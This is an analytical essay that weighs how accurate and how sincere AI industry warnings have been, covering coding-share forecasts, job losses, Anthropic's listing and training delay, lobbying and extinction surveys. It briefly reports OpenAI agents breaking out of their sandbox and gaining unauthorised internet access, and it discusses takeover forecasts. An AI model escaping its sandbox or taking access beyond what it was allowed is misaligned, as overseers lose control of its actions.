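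Nobody has an agreed test for sentience, so we can't be certain whether Lemoine was right, but his evidence was weak. A model trained on human writing will produce sentences about fear whether or not it feels any, and LaMDA also wrote that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, which it didn't have. Lemoine had prompted LaMDA by asking whether it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient. He told the Post that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist. In 2023 Google put a version of LaMDA into Bard, its public chatbot, and the many more people who could then use it found nothing to support his claim.

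Lemoine had direct access, appears to have been sincere, and lost his job over the claim. His case shows that a warner with all three in their favour can still misread the evidence.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it was writing essentially all of it. He was speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025 and the second in March 2026.

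He did not say whose code he meant. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, used the most generous reading, that he meant Anthropic's own. About seven months after the forecast, the post estimated that AI was writing around half of the code that engineers merged into Anthropic's shared software.

The share kept rising, and Anthropic now reports more than 90%:

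| Date | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Code merged at Anthropic | Low single digits |
| October 2025 | Code merged at Anthropic (Redwood Research's estimate) | About 50% |
| May 2026 | Code merged at Anthropic | More than 80% |
| September 2026 | Code "contributions" at Anthropic | More than 90% |
| April 2026 | New code at Google | 75% |
| September 2026 | Proposed changes on GitHub that an AI agent drafted | More than 40% |

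The first and third figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The September figure comes from the prospectus for its share sale. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the prospectus does not define a contribution. The definition matters because, according to The Decoder, Anthropic's leaders were already estimating more than 90% in the spring if they included scripts and experimental code. On the stricter measure, Anthropic probably reached 90% more than 14 months after the forecast, so Amodei was right about the direction, but the change took two to five times as long as he predicted.

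For the rest of the industry, the forecast was further off. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google's share had risen from 50% the previous autumn. It also cites a survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, agents drafted only 17% of proposed changes in March 2026, a year after the forecast. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the September figure of more than 40% counts only agents GitHub could detect, so the true share may be higher. Nobody has measured the share for all code.

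Amodei judged his prediction more generously. In an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, in autumn 2025, he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams" when Benioff pressed him. Redwood Research was more troubled by this than by the missed deadline, and recommended trusting precise figures in Anthropic's official documents over Amodei's spoken remarks. A later remark by one of his employees supports that advice. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune, but four months later the official figure for merged code was only "more than 80%". Redwood Research takes AI seriously, and its post gives a roughly 20% chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years.

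### Entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. In an interview two months later, the host repeated the claim about jobs to him (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). The earliest date has passed, but the forecast remains open until May 2030.

There is no sign yet of mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). That is 6.9 million people, while a rate of 10% would mean about 17 million. But the rate can be low because people have stopped looking for work, and the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Employers also cut 6,000 jobs in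 November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

The national rate is a poor test of the first part of the forecast, because beginners in office jobs are a small share of the workforce. The best-known study of them, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. That is a serious loss if AI caused it, but it is far less than half, and higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring may explain some of it.

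*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) suggests why jobs might change more slowly than the technology. The study tracked 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output or employment. Code review was the bottleneck with AI agents, because colleagues took longer to check the code and sent more of it back for revision.

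### People who expected less

Insiders who played down AI have also made wrong predictions. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that pushing a table also moves the object on top of it. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer questions of this kind. LeCun's broader claim, that such models lack a real understanding of the physical world, is harder to judge. Demis Hassabis, who called human-level AI "many decades away" in 2015, has since moved his estimate to around 2030.

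The LessWrong discussion of Musk's comment shows the same problem on a smaller scale. One participant, an AI developer, called fears about AI "pseudo-scientific" and expected his team to surpass human performance on a wide range of tasks by 2018. Asked what that meant, he said he could not disclose confidential research. He also ridiculed the idea that people clever enough to build AI agents would let them "break out of the lab and kill everyone". OpenAI's agents have since broken out of the lab. Another commenter with a technical background was more accurate, writing that nothing from DeepMind would escape onto the internet any time soon.

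Outside sceptics have a mixed record. Gary Marcus correctly predicted GPT-4's main faults, but in March 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning, the method behind all current language models, has since produced much more capable systems. Marcus was mostly arguing, though, that deep learning would not become reliable without help from other methods, and reliability is still a problem.

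The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament is a fairer test because participants recorded their probabilities in advance. One question was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who had excellent records on other subjects, gave it a 2.3% chance on average, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Most of these forecasters had no commercial interest in AI, yet they underestimated its progress by more than Amodei overestimated it.

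### Capability and harm

Insiders who raised the alarm about AI have tended to predict new capabilities too early, while people who played AI down have tended to predict them too late. Amodei was off by about a year, and several of his opponents were off by much more. Doubling or tripling alarmed insiders' timelines for new capabilities would have given fairly accurate forecasts so far.

The alarmed insiders have been less accurate about harm. Musk's deadline passed without the disaster he feared, the abuse OpenAI expected from GPT-2 came years later and in a milder form, and job losses have barely begun, if at all. Those who stayed calm have so far been right about catastrophe. This is weak evidence, though, because only a few forecasts of harm have reached their deadlines, and a danger that grows with capability would look harmless in its early years.

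Harm also depends on much more than the model. A propagandist with a good text generator still needs readers, and a company that wants to replace its junior staff still needs someone to check the work. AI lab staff have no special knowledge of these obstacles, which probably explains why they have predicted what models could do better than they have predicted the consequences.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

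A warning can look wrong because people acted on it. Programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been exaggerated.

Countries that spent far less than others on Y2K repairs, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few serious failures, which suggests that at least some of the spending was unnecessary. Similarly, OpenAI eventually released the full GPT-2 model it had withheld, and the predicted harm still didn't occur. It is hard to argue that precautions kept Musk's forecast from coming true, since hardly anyone restricted AI between 2014 and 2024.

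Current warnings will be harder to judge than past ones. If the industry slows down as Amodei wants, and no swarm of agents becomes able to cause a catastrophe, his supporters will credit the slowdown and his critics will call the warning another false alarm. Both sides would need to say now what they expect to happen without a slowdown.

Warnings can also bring a danger closer. Altman helped found OpenAI partly because he feared that Google would build advanced AI first, and OpenAI then sped up the race to build it.

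### Memorable failures

People remember forecasts that failed spectacularly, so a list of famous forecasts is not a fair sample. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an essay for the British campaign group Pull The Plug, compares the warnings of September 2026 with Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would be gone in two years, Mark Zuckerberg's hopes for the metaverse, and Musk's forecast of a person on Mars within ten years. These examples are good reasons to distrust technologists' optimism about their own projects, but none is a warning or concerns AI. Jones also writes, three months after OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox, that fears about jobs and loss of control have not come to pass, although he accepts that rogue AI poses serious risks.

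People defending the insiders can be selective too, mentioning Gates's early look at GPT-4 and leaving out LaMDA. The only real way to prevent this is to record forecasts before anyone knows the answers and then score all of them, as the 2022 tournament did.

### Forecasts still open

Several forecasts by prominent people have deadlines in the next few years. Most need stricter definitions before anyone can score them, and the tests below are suggestions.

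| Forecast | Deadline | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet | March to September 2027 | Agents seize and keep most of a large, realistic and well-defended test network, or do so outside a test | The best agents still fail such tests in September 2027 |
| Anthropic: AI could do tasks that take a person weeks | End of 2027 | Independent tests show agents finishing such tasks reliably | Agents succeed only at shorter tasks |
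| Amodei: AI matches Nobel winners in many fields and can do any remote work | March 2027 to March 2029 | Employers can give AI almost any remote job for weeks at a time | People are still clearly better at many such jobs in 2029 |
| Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | May 2030 | Such jobs fall by about half, mostly because of AI | They fall by much less |
| Musk: artificial general intelligence by 2029 | End of 2029 | AI equals people at nearly all intellectual work | It clearly does not |
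| Marcus: AI will manage no more than two of five hard tasks | End of 2029 | Two or fewer done | Three or more done |
| Amodei: AI could cure most major diseases | September 2031 to September 2036 | Cures exist for most of the leading causes of death | Most remain incurable |

Amodei was 70% to 80% confident in the forecast about Nobel winners, so a miss would count against him only moderately. A forecaster who says 75% should be wrong a quarter of the time. In 2022, Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet on his five tasks, which Musk didn't accept. The tasks include working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

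The botnet forecast will reach its date first, in September 2027. It concerns only what a swarm could do, so neither a quiet internet nor a large botnet at that point would settle whether Amodei was right. The Conficker worm, for example, infected millions of computers in 2008 and 2009 without taking over the internet. Amodei mentions hundreds of billions of dollars in damage and a botnet that persists, so a successful test would have to include defenders who try to remove it.

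The most frightening forecasts are the hardest to check. According to Axios, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and Musk has put it as high as 20%, but neither figure has a deadline. Redwood Research instead asks Anthropic and Amodei, its chief executive, for predictions about the next three to twelve months. These would include which software tasks AI will be able to complete alone and how much it will speed up the company's engineers.

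## What the warnings have earned and cost those who give them

It may take years to find out whether the warnings were right, but share prices, lobbying records and release dates already provide some evidence about the motives of the people giving them. If the warnings are mainly self-serving, we would expect these people to have gained from them and to avoid acting on them whenever that would cost them money.

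### Anthropic's share price

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, in the largest stock-market debut on record. On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day. They closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

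The rise in Anthropic's shares does not show that investors reward caution, because the essay was not the only news. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes the rise mainly to the weekend's rumours that Anthropic had broken widely used encryption, along with a Reuters report that day that an announcement was coming. Some investors were evidently trading on the encryption story, since shares in cybersecurity companies also jumped, Cloudflare's by 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks' by 10.1%, according to a Korean market report, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026).

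Many AI-related shares were also recovering from a bad month. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) reports gains of more than 10% for Seagate and Western Digital, two data storage companies that had not delayed any AI models. Anthropic's own shares had fallen into the $70s the week before, so some buyers probably just thought they were cheap. Anthropic's shares began to recover before the essay, rising almost 11% on Friday 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

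Economists use a method called an event study to separate causes like these. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes the procedure. A researcher estimates what the share would have returned without the event and subtracts that from what it did return. The difference is the "abnormal return". The estimate usually comes from a simple model:

expected return = α + β × market return

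Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is the share's average return when the market does not move. A researcher working with daily prices might estimate both from the 120 trading days before the event, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six trading days by then.

For newly listed companies, researchers sometimes assume that α is 0 and β is 1, and subtract the market's return from the stock's. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45% that Monday, so this method gives Anthropic an abnormal return of about 14.4%. MacKinlay recommends it only when there is no alternative, because it can be biased. If Anthropic's shares move three times as much as the market, the figure falls to about 11.5%.

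Even 11.5% would be remarkable for most large companies, but Anthropic's shares had already been moving by similar amounts without an essay to prompt them. The same shortcut gives an abnormal return of 8.7% for the previous Friday. On 20 November, their second day of trading, the shares fell more than 10% (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). If Anthropic's abnormal returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is a rough guess, a move as large as Monday's in either direction would happen by chance on about 15% of days.

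The timing within the day is more informative. Investors should react to public news almost at once, so the essay could most easily explain the 7% rise at the opening, though investors had also had all weekend to hear the rumours. The Reuters report or the general recovery better fits the climb from about $98 to $106 later in the day. The essay may still have contributed to that climb, because it was more than 4,000 words long and not every investor will have read it before the market opened.

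Comparing Anthropic with its competitors instead of the whole market would create a different problem, because news about one company can move its rivals' shares. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the economics consultancy Brattle, warns of this effect and gives the example of bad news at Intel raising AMD's share price. Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4% that Monday. It competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it, so its shares could have risen because of Anthropic's delay, Anthropic's rising value, or neither.

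A convincing study would pool many safety delays at several listed companies, record when each announcement came out, and leave out days with other major news. MacKinlay's main example uses 600 earnings announcements by 30 companies. Nobody seems to have done such a study yet, and there may not have been enough delays for one.

The closest research examines how share prices respond to model releases and other AI news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses records of AI use to identify companies whose shares rise and fall with that use. Around the release of a frontier model, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. After adjustment for other known influences on returns, the difference was 0.9% and only marginally significant. *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (Campos-Martins, 2024) links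 sudden swings across AI companies' shares to acquisitions, new products and regulation. Neither study tests how investors react when a developer holds a model back.

Alarming predictions can move the shares of companies that AI might replace or disrupt. In February 2026, shares in DoorDash, American Express, Uber and Mastercard each fell at least 4% after a pessimistic memo about AI mentioned them, according to Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026). Those companies' losses don't show that people who write such memos make money.

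Even a perfect event study would show only what investors thought of the delay, not why Amodei ordered it. A chief executive who postpones a product can't normally expect the share price to jump. The study also couldn't measure what the September essay was worth to Anthropic, because the company had no public share price then.

Amodei describes a more definite benefit: a reputation for safety helps Anthropic hire. He writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, after which those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It is a sensible way to spread good habits, but sounding responsible also helps Anthropic recruit some of the scarcest employees in the world. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that applicants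 might praise a practice because they want the job, which would make it look more important to recruitment than it is.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI, by contrast, decided not to go public in 2026, although it had submitted the paperwork for a listing in June and investors had expected it to go ahead. "Given everything happening with safety", Altman said in an interview published on 12 September, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", as quoted in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (Ingham, 2026).

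If safety was the real reason for the delay, OpenAI gave up a chance to raise a very large sum and let its main competitor go public first. But Altman may have had other reasons. Reuters had reported in October 2025, long before the summer's incidents, that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, was telling associates that the company was aiming for a 2027 listing, so the delay may have returned OpenAI to an earlier plan. A public company also has to publish detailed accounts every quarter, which is unattractive for one losing billions of dollars. OpenAI had raised more than $100 billion from private investors earlier in 2026, so it could wait without running out of money.

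Safety could have been both a genuine reason and a commercial one, because a listing during a safety crisis would have exposed OpenAI to awkward questions and lawsuits from new shareholders. Altman's statement would be stronger evidence if he had named safety work that OpenAI had to finish before listing.

Anthropic went ahead with its own listing nine weeks later while giving much the same warnings. Listing gives a company money that it could spend on safety or on a bigger model, and gives outside investors a say in that choice, so it isn't obviously the less safe option.

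### Lobbying

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and revoke the licence of any company that broke the agency's safety rules. He also said new rules should not stop small companies and open-source developers from innovating.

OpenAI had been making a different case in Europe. Time magazine reported in June 2023, from documents it had obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied officials in 2022 to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI had argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The version that the European Parliament approved no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, a change that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all lobbied for. Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman said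 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within two days.

The two positions can be reconciled, since OpenAI could have believed that future models needed licences and that GPT-3, which was not very dangerous, didn't. But it was asking for strict rules on products it had not built yet and light rules on a product it was selling.

Altman's later testimony is harder to reconcile with his warnings. In May 2025 he told senators that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Models had become far more capable in the two years since he had proposed licences, so if he had proposed them in response to the danger, his support should have grown.

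OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024, arguing that the federal government should set such rules instead. Anthropic first asked for changes, including removing the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk said California should probably pass the bill, although it would have applied to his own company, xAI.

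A milder successor, Senate Bill 53, became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed Europe's code of practice or a federal testing agreement.

Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53, because it already published a safety policy. But most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a company that wanted to burden start-ups would have had little reason to support it.

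The companies have also disagreed about pre-emption, in which a federal law stops states from making their own. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

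Amodei's second essay takes a similar position. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. He also says that complying with it should not shield AI companies from lawsuits when they fail to take reasonable care. This fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic wants a mild law to avoid harsher ones, since the company could still face stricter state laws and jury trials. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical of the essay, strongly agrees with him on both points.

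### Money in the 2026 elections

People connected to the AI companies funded both sides of the argument over AI regulation in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave with his wife, Anna. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

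Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money, not the company's. Still, he was paying to defeat someone who had written AI regulation, although Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for regulation. This fits the self-interest view better than anything Altman has said in public. Brockman could reply that he objects to a patchwork of state laws and would welcome a good federal law.

Anthropic's donation is harder to interpret. A company might pay to elect legislators who would regulate it because it fears its own technology, or because it expects the regulations to hurt its competitors more.

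The spending doesn't appear to have produced a Congress friendly to the industry. Democrats won sweeping victories in November, and AP lists the possibility of tougher restrictions among the reasons investors had become nervous about AI shares.

### Musk's company and Aschenbrenner's fund

Musk incorporated xAI on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the pause letter that he signed. He would have lost almost nothing by pausing, because he had no model to pause, and he would have gained time to hire researchers and buy chips. The company released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023. In xAI's own tests it was better than GPT-3.5 but worse than GPT-4, which the letter set as the limit, so he could have trained it even if every laboratory had complied with the pause.

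Critics reasonably saw Musk as a latecomer asking the leaders to wait. But he had been warning about AI for almost nine years by then, and when he introduced xAI that July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but didn't think this was realistic. He would probably have signed the letter whether he was frightened, calculating or both, so his signature is very weak evidence of his motive.

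After publishing *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund of the same name to invest based on his forecast. The fund buys shares in companies that should gain from rapid progress in AI, such as chipmakers and power suppliers, and bets against some that should lose. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had returned 47% after fees in the first half of that year.

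Investing in this way is good evidence that Aschenbrenner believes what he wrote about the speed of AI, because he would lose money if he were wrong. It also gives him a reason to persuade other people, because his chip shares become more valuable if his readers buy them after he does, whether or not the forecast is right.

The fund bets on Aschenbrenner's prediction that AI will become extremely powerful, but not on his warning that it could be dangerous. Someone who expected AI to be extremely powerful and perfectly safe would buy the same shares. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so the fund's profits can't show whether he is right to worry, or even how much he does. He wanted the American government to take over the race to superintelligence, but that wouldn't hurt the fund much, because a government project would still need chips and electricity.

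### Sacks's challenge

Sacks said in September that OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down by themselves or be judged to be electioneering or seeking regulatory capture. This is a useful challenge but a poor test of sincerity, because an honest company might refuse to slow down alone. RogerDearnaley explains why in a LessWrong comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Suppose Amodei thinks there is an 80% chance of things going well if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, but a 60% chance if a competitor does. Then stopping alone would make the world more dangerous, while persuading everyone to slow down could make it safer. The reasoning is valid, but the head of every laboratory can use it, and they can't all be running the safest one. Altman gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI.

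It is fairer to ask whether the companies gave up anything they could have kept. At first they didn't seem to. Four days after Amodei's first essay, a TechRadar column, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, pointed out that nobody had named a model that the new caution would delay. The evidence from the next eleven weeks was more mixed.

| Date in 2026 | What the companies did |
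|---|---|
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 October | Google gave selected users Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 9 November | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| 18 November | Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks |
| November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the public |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares began trading |
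| 30 November | Anthropic announced its training delay, staff transfers and a 14-day waiting period |

OpenAI's pause was expensive, but it came only after one of its models had gained unauthorised internet access, when a company that cared only about its reputation might also have stopped work. The pause shows that OpenAI will bear some cost after something goes wrong, which is less than Sacks asked for.

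The releases are weaker evidence against the companies than they seem, because developers had probably begun work on most of these models before September. If the companies had cut back on training the day after Amodei's essay, customers might not have noticed until 2027. But the companies could have held back finished models, and there is no public sign that any did so to slow the race.

Anthropic's six-week delay is the closest thing to what Sacks demanded. Amodei said no incident had prompted it and called it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He promised to extend it if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. But six weeks is between 6% and 12% of the one or two extra years he had hoped for in his first essay.

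The delay also comes while Anthropic is moving unusually fast. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News. At that speed, even a complete six-week stop would leave 46 weeks of work in the year, equal to about 92 weeks at the old pace. Anthropic delayed only the pretraining of one model.

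Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. If so, it would have presented its ordinary schedule as a sacrifice. Others replied that faking a pause would risk Anthropic's reputation for a small gain, and that an employee would probably expose it. Their argument is reasonable, particularly given Anthropic's recent public resignations, but it doesn't prove that the pause was genuine.

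Staff transfers would be harder to fake. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These people could otherwise have been improving the next product. Some of the work also has commercial value, since better security makes it harder to steal models that were expensive to train.

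The waiting period is the clearest case of Amodei asking for more from a law than from his own company. To limit recursive self-improvement, he wants to require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. His defenders can say that a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so a long wait would set the company back less against them. Critics can say that two weeks is too short to learn much about a new model if the danger is as urgent as he claims.

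The timing of the announcement also supports both sides. It came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company already had the new investors' money. Announcing it before the sale would have been a braver test of what those investors thought. But the announcement also came almost four weeks after the elections. If the warnings had been an election ploy, as Sacks suggested they might be, Anthropic had no reason to make an expensive gesture at the end of November.

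The harshest criticism of Anthropic that month came from people who agree that AI is dangerous. The Center for AI Safety had published the 2023 extinction statement that Amodei signed. Days before the listing, a coalition it organised declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Jacob Coxon spoke to them. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company, some arguing that it had pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

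Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to copy its safety practices, but also encourages them to race by building some of the best models. He thinks this might be worthwhile if its practices were adequate, but he considers them "woefully inadequate". Amodei acknowledges the tension and argues that the company has more influence when it is ahead. He concedes that a company that isn't leading still has some influence, though less, and Mowshowitz takes that as a reason for Anthropic to stop trying to lead.

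Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says it doesn't always. If Anthropic's safety work is behind schedule in January, Amodei will face another such choice, between extending the delay, with shareholders watching, and starting to train the model anyway.

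## Whether people with no stake are as worried

If the warnings come from either inside knowledge or self-interest, people at AI companies should say they are more worried than other experts do. They have seen more, which could make them more worried, and they have more to gain, which could lead them to claim more worry than they feel. If the worry comes from public arguments instead, the difference should be smaller, since anyone can read those. The ideal test would ask large samples of insiders and similar outsiders the same question about extinction. No published survey seems to have done this, but several come close enough to be useful.

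### AI researchers and forecasters

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About 15% of the people they contacted replied. They checked for participation bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but people who worry about AI may still have been more willing to answer.

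In one survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely it was that AI would drive humanity extinct or leave it in "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

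The median was highest, at 10%, in the version that asked specifically about people failing to control AI. This is odd, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the answers evidently depended on what the question brought to mind. Forecasts of timing were even less stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that two ways of asking when AI would replace human labour produced medians more than 69 years apart. The survey is therefore good evidence that many researchers took extinction seriously, but not a reliable guide to how likely it is.

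Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would not have stood out much among these researchers. But he was talking about the next ten years, and the survey question had no deadline, so his estimate is more alarming than the same percentage from them. Some of the respondents work for AI companies, so the survey doesn't cleanly separate people with a stake from people without one.

The table compares the survey with other estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the figures for Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects those for Hubinger, Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams.

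| Who | Position | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Mostly outside AI | 0.38% (median) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | Mixed | 3% (median) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Mixed | 5% (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline |
| Bengio, 2023 | University professor | 20% | AI turning out catastrophic |
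| Amodei | Runs Anthropic | 10% to 25% | A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Works at Anthropic | More than 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Irving, 2026 | Formerly at Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction, no deadline given |
| Williams, 2026 | Works at OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

The individuals in the table spoke up partly because they were worried, so they probably don't represent their colleagues. The superforecasters' figure is harder to dismiss, because they spent months debating extinction with more worried specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and hardly changed their minds. So the public arguments for danger don't persuade everyone who hears them. But the tournament took place before ChatGPT was released, and the same forecasters greatly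 underestimated how soon AI would do well at the mathematical olympiad.

The institute has since set up a larger panel that it consults regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most of its superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a government-run geopolitical forecasting tournament. The panel's experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, so some of them have a stake too.

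In April and May 2026 the panel considered AI that could beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Amodei expects something similar by March 2029.

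Most of these forecasters also expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, including 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters. Those answers don't show what they think about extinction. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

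The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress again. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The panel answered before the summer's break-ins and the autumn's results in mathematics, so its members may now expect faster progress.

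Academics have been more doubtful about the technology. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Those respondents disagree with the laboratories, but someone can doubt that larger language models will match people at everything and still fear what a swarm of agents could do. Many academics have also built careers on other methods, so their reputations could suffer if the laboratories are right.

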